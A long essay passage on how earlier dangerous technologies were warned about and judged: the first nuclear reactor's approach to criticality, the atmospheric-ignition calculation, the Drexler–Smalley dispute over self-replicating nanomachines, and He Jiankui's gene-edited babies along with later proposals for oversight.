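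Szilard also worried that Belgium might sell uranium from the Congo to Germany. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see him. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction, but he understood it at once. Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections in the White House, then persuaded Szilard to write to President Roosevelt instead and offered to deliver the letter. Szilard drafted it, and Einstein signed it. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as almost certain in the immediate future, and extremely powerful bombs as "conceivable", though much less certain. It gave no probabilities, so Roosevelt could have read "conceivable" as a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

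Sachs did not see the president until October. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October. The Army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner replied that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite and other materials, which arrived the following spring. Until then, by Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

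In February 1940 Szilard threatened to publish a paper on how to build a graphite reactor. He sent it to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold it, and Einstein then warned the White House that it would appear unless someone stopped it. Another meeting followed. In June, Briggs assembled a technical group and told its members at the start of their meeting that he would dissolve the group at the end. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and the reaction failed, Congress might ask why it had listened to people who were not long-standing citizens. Columbia's $40,000 contract had begun by 1 November 1940, fifteen months after Einstein's first letter. Even in 1941, the visiting physicist Mark Oliphant found that Briggs had locked the MAUD documents in a safe without showing them to his committee.

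Szilard was not a neutral witness to these delays, but dated letters support much of his chronology. They suggest that officials feared the embarrassment of a false alarm more than the consequences of missing a real threat, even when the next test cost only a few thousand dollars. By warning the government about a German bomb, the physicists were also in effect asking it to build an American one, since that was the obvious response.

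Szilard had less success with secrecy. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America withhold any finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay them. Joliot's team published in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi now saw no point in waiting, but Szilard argued that Joliot would agree to secrecy once he found that others knew his results and he didn't know theirs. The department head decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois, whom Szilard had told in confidence, already knew of the work.

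The second attempt at secrecy worked. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but the head of the department sided with Szilard. German physicists made their own measurement the next year, got too high a figure and turned from graphite to heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. Secrecy also made it harder to give a convincing warning, because the results Szilard wanted to hide were his best evidence.

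### Measuring the approach to criticality

In 1942 Fermi's team at the University of Chicago began building the first reactor, a "pile" of graphite bricks and uranium lumps in a squash court under a sports stadium. They needed to know when it would become self-sustaining. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, defines this threshold using the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost through absorption and leakage in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, grows if k is above 1, and sustains itself if k is exactly 1, when the pile is said to be critical.

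Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so there are always some to count. Below the threshold, each of these neutrons leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

M is called the subcritical multiplication. It is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The count rises slowly for most of the way and very steeply at the end, so it is hard to judge by eye how close the threshold is. The inverse is much easier to use because 1/M = 1 − k, which falls to zero exactly when the pile becomes critical. Reactor operators plot the inverse as they go and extend the line to zero. They rarely know their neutron source's strength, so they plot the starting count divided by the current one, as DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains.

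Fermi's team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile each night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. The reading, A, was proportional to the number of neutrons there. A larger pile has a higher reading simply because it is larger. Even in a structure whose k would be exactly 1 at infinite size, A grows with the square of the effective radius, R. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A instead of 1/A. These are some of the readings in his report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, which the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1952:

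| Layers built | Foil reading, A | R²/A | Critical layer, by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

The last column, which is not Fermi's, gives the layer at which a straight line through that row's R²/A and the one above it would reach zero. Fermi drew a curve through all his readings and put the critical point at about the 56th layer. At layer 36 the foil reading was under 4 percent of what it would be at layer 54, so someone watching only that number might have felt safe, but R²/A had already fallen by more than 60 percent. The early straight-line predictions were all too low, by up to eight layers, so anyone relying on them would have stopped too soon rather than too late. They became more accurate as the pile grew.

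The measurements also corrected a bad forecast. The designers had planned a complete sphere, but according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Small test piles had led the team to underestimate k by 0.003 or 0.004, so if they had relied on the design instead of the measurements, they would have passed the threshold unexpectedly.

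By the night of 1 December 1942, Fermi's team knew which layer of the pile would be the last. Anderson, in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, recalled an agreement to stop at that layer, lock the neutron-absorbing cadmium rods in place and go home. He thought it was the 51st or 53rd layer, but Fermi's report puts the final one at 57. The next day the team drew out the last rod in stages. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, Fermi correctly predicted each time where on the chart the neutron trace would level off. With the rods fully out, the multiplication factor k was about 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled roughly every minute. The team let the pile reach about half a watt and shut it down.

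The method worked because the physicists knew beforehand that the threshold was at k = 1, could measure their distance from it while still safely below, and could stop after any layer. Few dangerous technologies meet all three conditions. The physicists also couldn't use the neutron count to predict when someone would have a bomb, and nobody outside the project could see it. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a $350 million plant based on the pile, without waiting for proof that the pile would work.

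### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The bomb raised the possibility of a threshold that nobody could approach gradually. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes a meeting at Berkeley in July 1942, where Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked on using a fission bomb to start fusion in hydrogen. Teller wondered whether the heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each heated region released enough energy to heat the next, the reaction would spread around the world. Bethe doubted this from the start, but Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, took it more seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

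The scenario was plausible, and it depended on quantities that physicists could estimate. In a report of August 1946, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made spreading more likely. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed, although electrical repulsion keeps most of them apart.

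Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at an extreme temperature, about 10 million electron-volts in physicists' units, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume, because energetic particles would escape from a small one before passing on their energy. Heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, whereas the first bombs fissioned about a kilogram. In a region large enough to burn, electrons would also lose energy in collisions with light, which would drain still more heat.

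This result is strong because it holds under assumptions chosen to make it fail. The three physicists still could not exclude some less simple way for the air to burn, and they called "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence poor. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, quotes this caveat as though they had written it before the first nuclear test in July 1945, but the report came thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, though it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched. Bethe recalled in 1991, in the interview behind Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

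Popular accounts often say that the physicists put the chance of disaster at three in a million. The figure goes back to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. In her account, it was a limit set in advance, above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculations put the chance slightly lower. In 1976 Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. The 1946 report supports him to the extent that it contains no odds, only a ratio of losses to gains of 1.6, which cannot be converted into a probability.

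A probability could still describe the chance that the argument itself was wrong. Fermi, Szilard and Anderson had been wrong about water in 1939 until Placzek happened to visit. The ignition calculation used pessimistic assumptions, so an error would have had to be much larger to matter, but before the test the physicists had less evidence to check it against. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, reexamined the problem and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty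 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

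## Self-replicating nanomachines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, microscopic machines that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, and Drexler described how this copying could run away. Nobody could check this risk as directly as physicists could check whether the atmosphere would ignite, by comparing the energy a reaction would gain with the energy it would lose.

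Suppose, as the book does in one illustration, that an assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such intervals, so one assembler becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. With unlimited resources, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice they would run out of something. Some bacteria double almost as fast in ideal conditions, and they stop when they have eaten their food. The frightening scenario therefore also assumes that the machines could feed on the living world. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes this scenario, in which replicators made of better materials than biology uses outcompete ordinary life for resources and drive it extinct. Drexler called this "grey goo".

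The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics dangerous in a new way, and that scientists should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. A member of a Royal Society working group recalled in *Physics World* that comments by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to banner headlines about nanorobots consuming the planet.

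### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. To steer a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom in the tiny region where it happens, which would take many "fingers". These would be too fat to fit, because they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to release an atom at the right moment. Smalley concluded that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded.

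Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented it to chemists along with three further letters. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers.

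Smalley accepted that a tool like an enzyme could work, but he objected that enzymes need water and so can't make anything that is unstable in it. He noted that living things don't make silicon crystals, steel or copper. In his view, a replicator that relied on enzymes would be a form of life, with life's vulnerabilities. One that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

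Drexler answered by describing a factory in which computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together. Keeping the molecules apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. He pointed out that chemists could already make diamond, metals and semiconductors, so a machine could use similar reactions with added control over position. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

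Experiments could have tested that last claim by counting the reactions that a positioned tool can carry out and recording how often each one fails, but neither man had such results. Drexler said that his calculations had survived a decade of scrutiny, and an article in The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. But surviving criticism is weak evidence that a machine would work when nobody has tried to build it. Smalley made the opposite mistake by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that the idea couldn't work. His letters give good reasons to expect assemblers to be very hard to make, but they don't show that assemblers are impossible.

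Neither Smalley nor Drexler offered a probability or a date, and both had a stake in the debate. Smalley feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for nanotechnology. He had read 30 essays by Houston-area students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he accused Drexler of scaring children. Drexler thought that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility was holding back research that the United States needed.

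The argument had also moved away from grey goo. Drexler's factory contained no roaming replicators, so even if he was right about the chemistry, the disaster was no more likely.

### How official reviews ranked the risk

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering jointly studied nanotechnology's risks. Many participants at one of their workshops thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some participants were more concerned about nanotubes and other nanoparticles, which might harm human health in unpredictable ways.

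The final report, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), put grey goo in an appendix. The working group wrote there that it had "heard no evidence" that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines "in the foreseeable future", and pointed regulators to more pressing concerns (quoted in Semiconductor Digest, *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*). This wording is better than "impossible" because it describes the state of the evidence and leaves room for new evidence. But the group did not specify how long "foreseeable" meant or what evidence would change its mind.

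Its main recommendations dealt with particles that companies were already making. It advised regulators to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new substances, even when the same material is familiar in larger pieces. It also called for nanoparticle ingredients in consumer products to pass a full safety assessment and for manufacturers to list them on the label. These were sensible priorities for a product regulator, because in 2004 toxicologists could test nanoparticles and nobody had an assembler to test.

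An American committee looked more closely at feasibility for the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found that self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a structure on their own, already worked for materials and simple devices such as medical sensors. The difficulty was complexity, because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting errors. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance of completing N independent steps without an error is

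(1 − p)ᴺ.

At a hypothetical error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, a product that takes 1,000 steps would come out right about 37 percent of the time, and one that takes 10,000 steps about 0.005 percent of the time. Factories and living cells keep errors from accumulating by removing bad parts and correcting mistakes as they go.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to shaping matter atom by atom. Scientists on an Australian project had already placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. If manufacturers kept halving the smallest features on their chips every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, although the committee warned that economics or physics might end the trend. Building large objects cheaply would be much harder, requiring very low error rates, very high speeds and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded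 that nobody could yet predict how close machines would come to meeting these requirements. It favoured funding experiments that could test the theory, a recommendation the Foresight Institute welcomed in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

### Accidents and weapons

By 2004 Drexler himself wanted people to stop talking about grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to the paper, systems that do not replicate themselves offer a simpler and more efficient route to molecular manufacturing. A fixed factory could not move around, live off natural materials or mutate, so engineers who wanted cheap goods would have no reason to build anything that could spread out of control.

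Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and bring little reward, but wanted governments to prohibit it. They worried more about other weapons made with the same technology, which would be easier to produce and more attractive to armies.

The argument is convincing about accidents, because surviving in the wild is a difficult ability that a factory doesn't need. It is less reassuring about war, because Drexler's factories could make more factories. The first country to have one might multiply its output very quickly and leave its rivals little time to respond.

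### Nordmann's "if and then"

Critics of nanotechnology ethics doubted that anyone should spend time on such questions. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) uses the term "foreshortening the conditional" for arguments that introduce something as a mere possibility and then treat it as settled. For example, a writer begins with "if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable in the next 20 to 50 years" and ends with "we need to prepare for an age of global abundance".

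Nordmann adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on futures that aren't credible instead of examining current developments. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also thinks advocates reverse the burden of proof by requiring anyone who declines to prepare for a speculative future to show that it won't happen.

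Nordmann is right that it is an error to think a future likely because nobody can rule it out, but his examples also show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. He criticizes a 2006 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Twenty years later, few people would say the time spent considering that possibility was wasted.

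Nordmann also criticizes a workshop's suggestion that brain implants might let paralysed patients communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. The participants extrapolated from an increase from 2 to 40 bits a minute in about four years. In 2023 a Stanford team reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, more than a third of normal conversational speed. The workshop's date was too early, but the prospect was not absurd. Nordmann's narrower doubt that such devices were on a path to reading thoughts still holds, because this implant decoded the woman's attempts to move her mouth.

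The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that an improbable outcome may still merit study if its consequences are severe enough, which follows from the cost-and-loss rule. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, and that ethicists should put their effort where it does the most good instead of restricting themselves to current or likely issues. Her position is stronger in principle, but acting on it requires some reason to think that early work would reduce the loss. In 2007 ethicists could do little about grey goo, so Nordmann's practical advice may have been right in that case even if his general rule was too strict.

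Others have tried to limit speculation without excluding it. Grunwald does not consider it applied ethics, but he accepts it as exploratory philosophy if writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, warns that unrealistic scenarios do harm if they divert attention from more urgent problems. The British academies avoided that harm by discussing grey goo in an appendix and focusing their main recommendations on nanoparticles.

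### Asking scientists what is plausible

A project at Arizona State University tried to remove implausible futures before anyone debated them. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes how the NanoFutures team turned claims from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction into ten "scenes", short product descriptions in the style of technical sales literature. The scenes included a chip that feeds information into a resting person's brain, and an injected drug that a radio signal activates if a prisoner crosses a boundary. None of the scenes Selin describes involved a self-replicating machine.

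Scientists and engineers then looked for technical reasons why each product would fail. They drew up roadmaps of the research it would need, estimated when the breakthroughs would come, and suggested terms for searching 4,700 publications for related work. One engineer rejected a tattoo whose magnetic ink would shift into new designs, because he calculated that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin. He proposed a removable tattoo instead. A senior scientist quickly approved a scheme to screen whole populations by sequencing DNA from sewage. That judgement has held up well, since health agencies began monitoring sewage widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, but one success is only weak evidence for this way of assessing products.

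Mass emails and hand-delivered scenes failed to recruit reviewers, and most of those who eventually took part already knew the centre or had worked on science policy, so they may have been unusually open to speculation. The team also let "plausible" cover feasible, realistic, possible, credible and defensible, which are different standards. When scientists objected that nobody was doing the necessary work, the facilitator asked whether the device would work if one technical hurdle were overcome. A yes establishes only Nordmann's "then", whereas the roadmaps came closer to assessing the "if". A dated list of breakthroughs could have served as a forecast to check later.

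### Warning signs that nobody agreed on

Fermi's team knew that their pile would become self-sustaining at k = 1. Replicators have a similar threshold, because their numbers grow if each machine makes, on average, more than one working copy before it wears out. Counting copies would give no warning, however, since a machine that can make only 99 percent of its own parts makes no copies. Useful indicators would have to track the abilities that replication depends on, such as the number of reactions a positioned tool can perform reliably, the error rate, the speed, and the share of its own parts a machine can make.

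Suppose, purely for illustration, that copying a machine takes 10 million steps and that a single mistake ruins the copy. At one error per million steps, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. At one error per 10 million steps, more than one in three succeeds. Someone tracking the error rate would see this tenfold improvement, which might otherwise go unnoticed until a replicator worked.

No official body set up such indicators or agreed on the values that should prompt action. The National Research Council committee came close when it named error rate, speed and efficiency, but it listed them as requirements for practical manufacturing.

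As of October 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler. In 2021 researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University reported that clumps of frog cells could gather loose cells into new clumps that did the same, but this was living tissue in a dish the researchers had stocked with cells, and the work did not bring Drexler's machines closer. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, which now looks far too early. Smalley may have been right about the chemistry. Few people may also have tried because they believed it couldn't be done, as Drexler complained. A record of error rates and the money spent on reducing them would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

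## Heritable genome editing and mirror life

Nobody knows whether Drexler's replicators could exist, but living cells copy themselves, and biologists can now edit the DNA they copy. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Dozens of people outside his team had known or suspected what he was doing, and none had alerted the public. Six years later, 38 scientists warned about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, though they thought nobody could make such bacteria for at least another decade.

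He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool adapted from bacteria that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors also use CRISPR to treat patients' blood or liver cells, but the patients' children don't inherit those changes. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell in the body, including future eggs or sperm, so the child may pass it on. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

### Conditions without a judge

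In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Even then, regulators would have to oversee it. The organisers judged that no proposed use met these conditions, but recommended revisiting the question regularly as knowledge advanced.

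The statement did not specify how many stray cuts in the DNA would be too many, or how anyone would recognise a consensus. It called for the academies to create a permanent forum, but did not make anyone responsible for deciding when the conditions were met. In 2017 a committee of the American academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". After the news of the twins broke, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the importance of these principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied. Nobody on Fermi's team could have relied on a personal feeling about k in this way, because they were all reading the same counter.

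Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, thinks the 2017 report helped bring about He Jiankui's experiment because it didn't draw a bright enough red line. Richard Hynes, one of the report's authors, replies that it is "straining the facts" to find any licence for the experiment in it. Hynes is right about the text, since the experiment met no serious medical need. But Hurlbut has a point too, because criteria that an experimenter can apply to himself won't stop someone determined to go ahead.

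### The experiment

Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) gives the most detailed account of He Jiankui's experiment. He recruited couples in which the husband had HIV, and tried to disable the gene CCR5 in their embryos. HIV uses the protein this gene makes to infect cells. Washing the sperm already kept the father's virus from reaching the child, so the edit could protect the children only from infection later in life. It also exposed them to the risk of unintended cuts elsewhere in their DNA.

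His public statements gave no hint of the plan and would have reassured anyone watching for warning signs. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for approval to do so. (The hospital later said it suspected that the signatures on the approval were forged.) That July, while recruitment was under way, he urged a CRISPR conference to go slowly.

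A woman was pregnant by April 2018, and the twins were born that October. He Jiankui planned to announce the births alongside a journal paper, but he had posted a description of the trial in an official Chinese registry. A reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found it and broke the story on 26 November, just before a second international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. At the summit, He Jiankui presented data showing that one of the girls had an unedited copy of the gene and so would not be protected. He also said that another woman was pregnant. He later served three years in prison.

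### Who knew, and what they did

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Ferrell was not an independent source, and some of the people he listed may only have suspected, but emails and interviews confirm important parts of the list. In April 2018, for example, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello received an email about the pregnancy headed "Success!", which the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Mello objected but stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company for eight more months.

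These are some of the others whom Science describes:

| Person | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Discouraged the plan, then urged him to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to the company | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Warned him about the risk to his career; privately hoped the experiment would fail |
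| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics; looked for investors |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist (Benjamin's father) | The plan, but not that the trial had begun | Tried to talk him out of it |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford paediatrician | The plan, in January 2018 | Argued against it for at least half an hour; assumed he had succeeded |

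People who had helped to write the rules knew that a colleague wanted to break them, or already had. Porteus had helped write the 2017 report. Pei Duanqing, who helped organise both summits, reportedly heard about the implanted embryos a few months before the second and strongly criticised He Jiankui. Pei declined to discuss it.

Others found out too late to prevent anything. The Associated Press showed the manuscript to the geneticist Kiran Musunuru only days before the Hong Kong summit, according to CASW's *Science or science fiction*. *Recent Human Germline Editing News*, a page by the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, reports that at least eight American scientists and the editors of *Nature* knew well ahead of the announcement and that none of them leaked it.

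If each of 60 people had an independent 5 percent chance of raising the alarm (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Since no alarm became public, either each person's chance of raising one was far lower or the same reasons kept most of them quiet. Many of them did share several reasons. A scientist in California had no obvious office to call about a study in Shenzhen. The rules were also unclear. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018), Chinese guidelines prohibited embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles", which leaves a lot of room for argument about what counts as a violation.

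Confidentiality mattered too. David Baltimore, who chaired the 2015 summit, thought anyone who hears of such a plan should tell someone. Porteus wasn't sure. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), he said science depends on people respecting confidences, though he might have described the case to a senior colleague without naming anyone. That would have been sensible, but it would have helped only if the colleague had known where to take the concern.

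Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, adds that those who knew defended their silence by saying they were unsure of He Jiankui's intentions. This is a weak excuse by the cost-and-loss rule. Even if Porteus had thought there was only a 10 percent chance that he had failed to dissuade He Jiankui, a discreet inquiry would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm to a child. The risk to Porteus himself was less trivial, because he might have wrongly accused a colleague.

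Some of them also had business ties to He Jiankui. Mello and Efcavitch advised his DNA-sequencing company, which had licensed a technique that Quake invented. There is no evidence that these ties kept any of them quiet. Stanford cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus after a review but did not release the details.

A warning could have arrived in time. Porteus heard about the plan in January 2018, up to three months before He Jiankui reported the first pregnancy, and Quake knew about it even earlier. Even a warning in April might have prevented the second pregnancy, which was still at an early stage in November.

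### A panel, a registry and a place to report

After the scandal, an international commission of the American academies and the Royal Society tried to design the missing institutions. Its report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), recommended a standing International Scientific Advisory Panel. The panel would meet at least once a year to review progress in the relevant technology and assess whether the laboratory evidence was good enough for a proposed use. Its members would include independent experts in genetics, medicine, ethics and law, and ideally people from communities affected by genetic disease.

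The commission defined a threshold as the boundary between an accepted use and one not currently accepted, and gave the decision about crossing it to a separate international body. Any first uses would probably involve only 10 to 20 cases, after which everyone should pause and review the results. The body would then recommend whether to allow a new class of use, considering ethics and public opinion as well as science. This division makes sense because experts can measure stray cuts but have no special authority over whether a society should want edited children. Both bodies would only advise, and governments could ignore them.

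The commission also wanted an international channel through which anyone could report concerns anonymously. Its staff would pass each complaint to the authorities in the country concerned and keep the details private until someone had investigated, to protect scientists from false accusations. The commission knew of no exact precedent, but pointed to the World Anti-Doping Agency, which lets anyone report suspected cheating in sport.

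This mechanism would have given Porteus somewhere to raise concerns. Its weak point is the national authority, which may be slow or have its own reasons to do nothing. Science reports that at least one Chinese politician knew of He Jiankui's work. The commission did recommend that the mechanism eventually disclose concerns publicly, which would make it harder for a government to suppress them.

An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) made similar proposals in *Human Genome Editing* (2021). It asked WHO to help create a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research. It also wanted a small group of experts to monitor WHO's registry of gene-editing trials, with a procedure for identifying worrying trials. It proposed another registry for laboratory research that has not yet reached patients.

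A registry is limited because people who want to hide an experiment won't register it. A registry entry did expose He Jiankui, but he filed it only after the birth, so it gave no lead time. Researchers would have more reason to register in advance if journals and clinics refused to deal with any trial that lacked an earlier entry.

WHO also describes a case that went better. In July 2019 its director-general asked regulators not to approve any clinical use of heritable editing. When a Russian researcher said publicly that he planned such a use, Russia's health ministry announced that it would not approve the work. WHO credits its own appeal for this decision, but that claim is hard to verify. Intervening was also much easier than in Shenzhen, because the researcher had announced his plan.

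The trial registry has existed since 2019. As of October 2026, no government or international agency appears to have set up the advisory panel, the body to judge thresholds or the international reporting route. The WHO committee had warned against giving the WHO duties without funding them, and a standing international body would have cost far more than anyone was then spending on the problem.

### Embryo editing as a business

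In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly want to treat existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage their work too. Charo had objected to moratoriums in 2019, asking whether anyone could believe that one would have stopped He Jiankui. A moratorium probably wouldn't have stopped him by itself, but if there had been a clear ban, Porteus and the others would have known that the experiment broke a rule, and it would have been easier to report.

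Companies have begun working towards the procedure anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups that reporters linked to embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for existing patients often cost millions.

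NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's laboratory in New York. The company tests gene editors, some of them designed with AI, on stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie hopes Origin's data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. She says she wants only to prevent disease.

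Newer editing methods are more accurate than the one He Jiankui used, but most scientists still think it is too early to make babies with them, and some think it may never be safe. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worries that Origin is giving families false hope and that a mistake would set back the whole field. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doesn't believe the companies' stated aims and thinks they really want to improve babies. Charo fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. This is a realistic worry, because in 2017 He Jiankui was already looking for investors in a "genetic medical tourism" company, based in China or perhaps Thailand.

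These companies' aims are public, so nobody needs a confidential hotline to learn them. But the questions from 2015 remain open. If Origin announces in a few years that its method is safe, each country's regulators will have to judge the claim themselves, and if one country turns a company down, it can try another.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves and can't replace each other. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to flip every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

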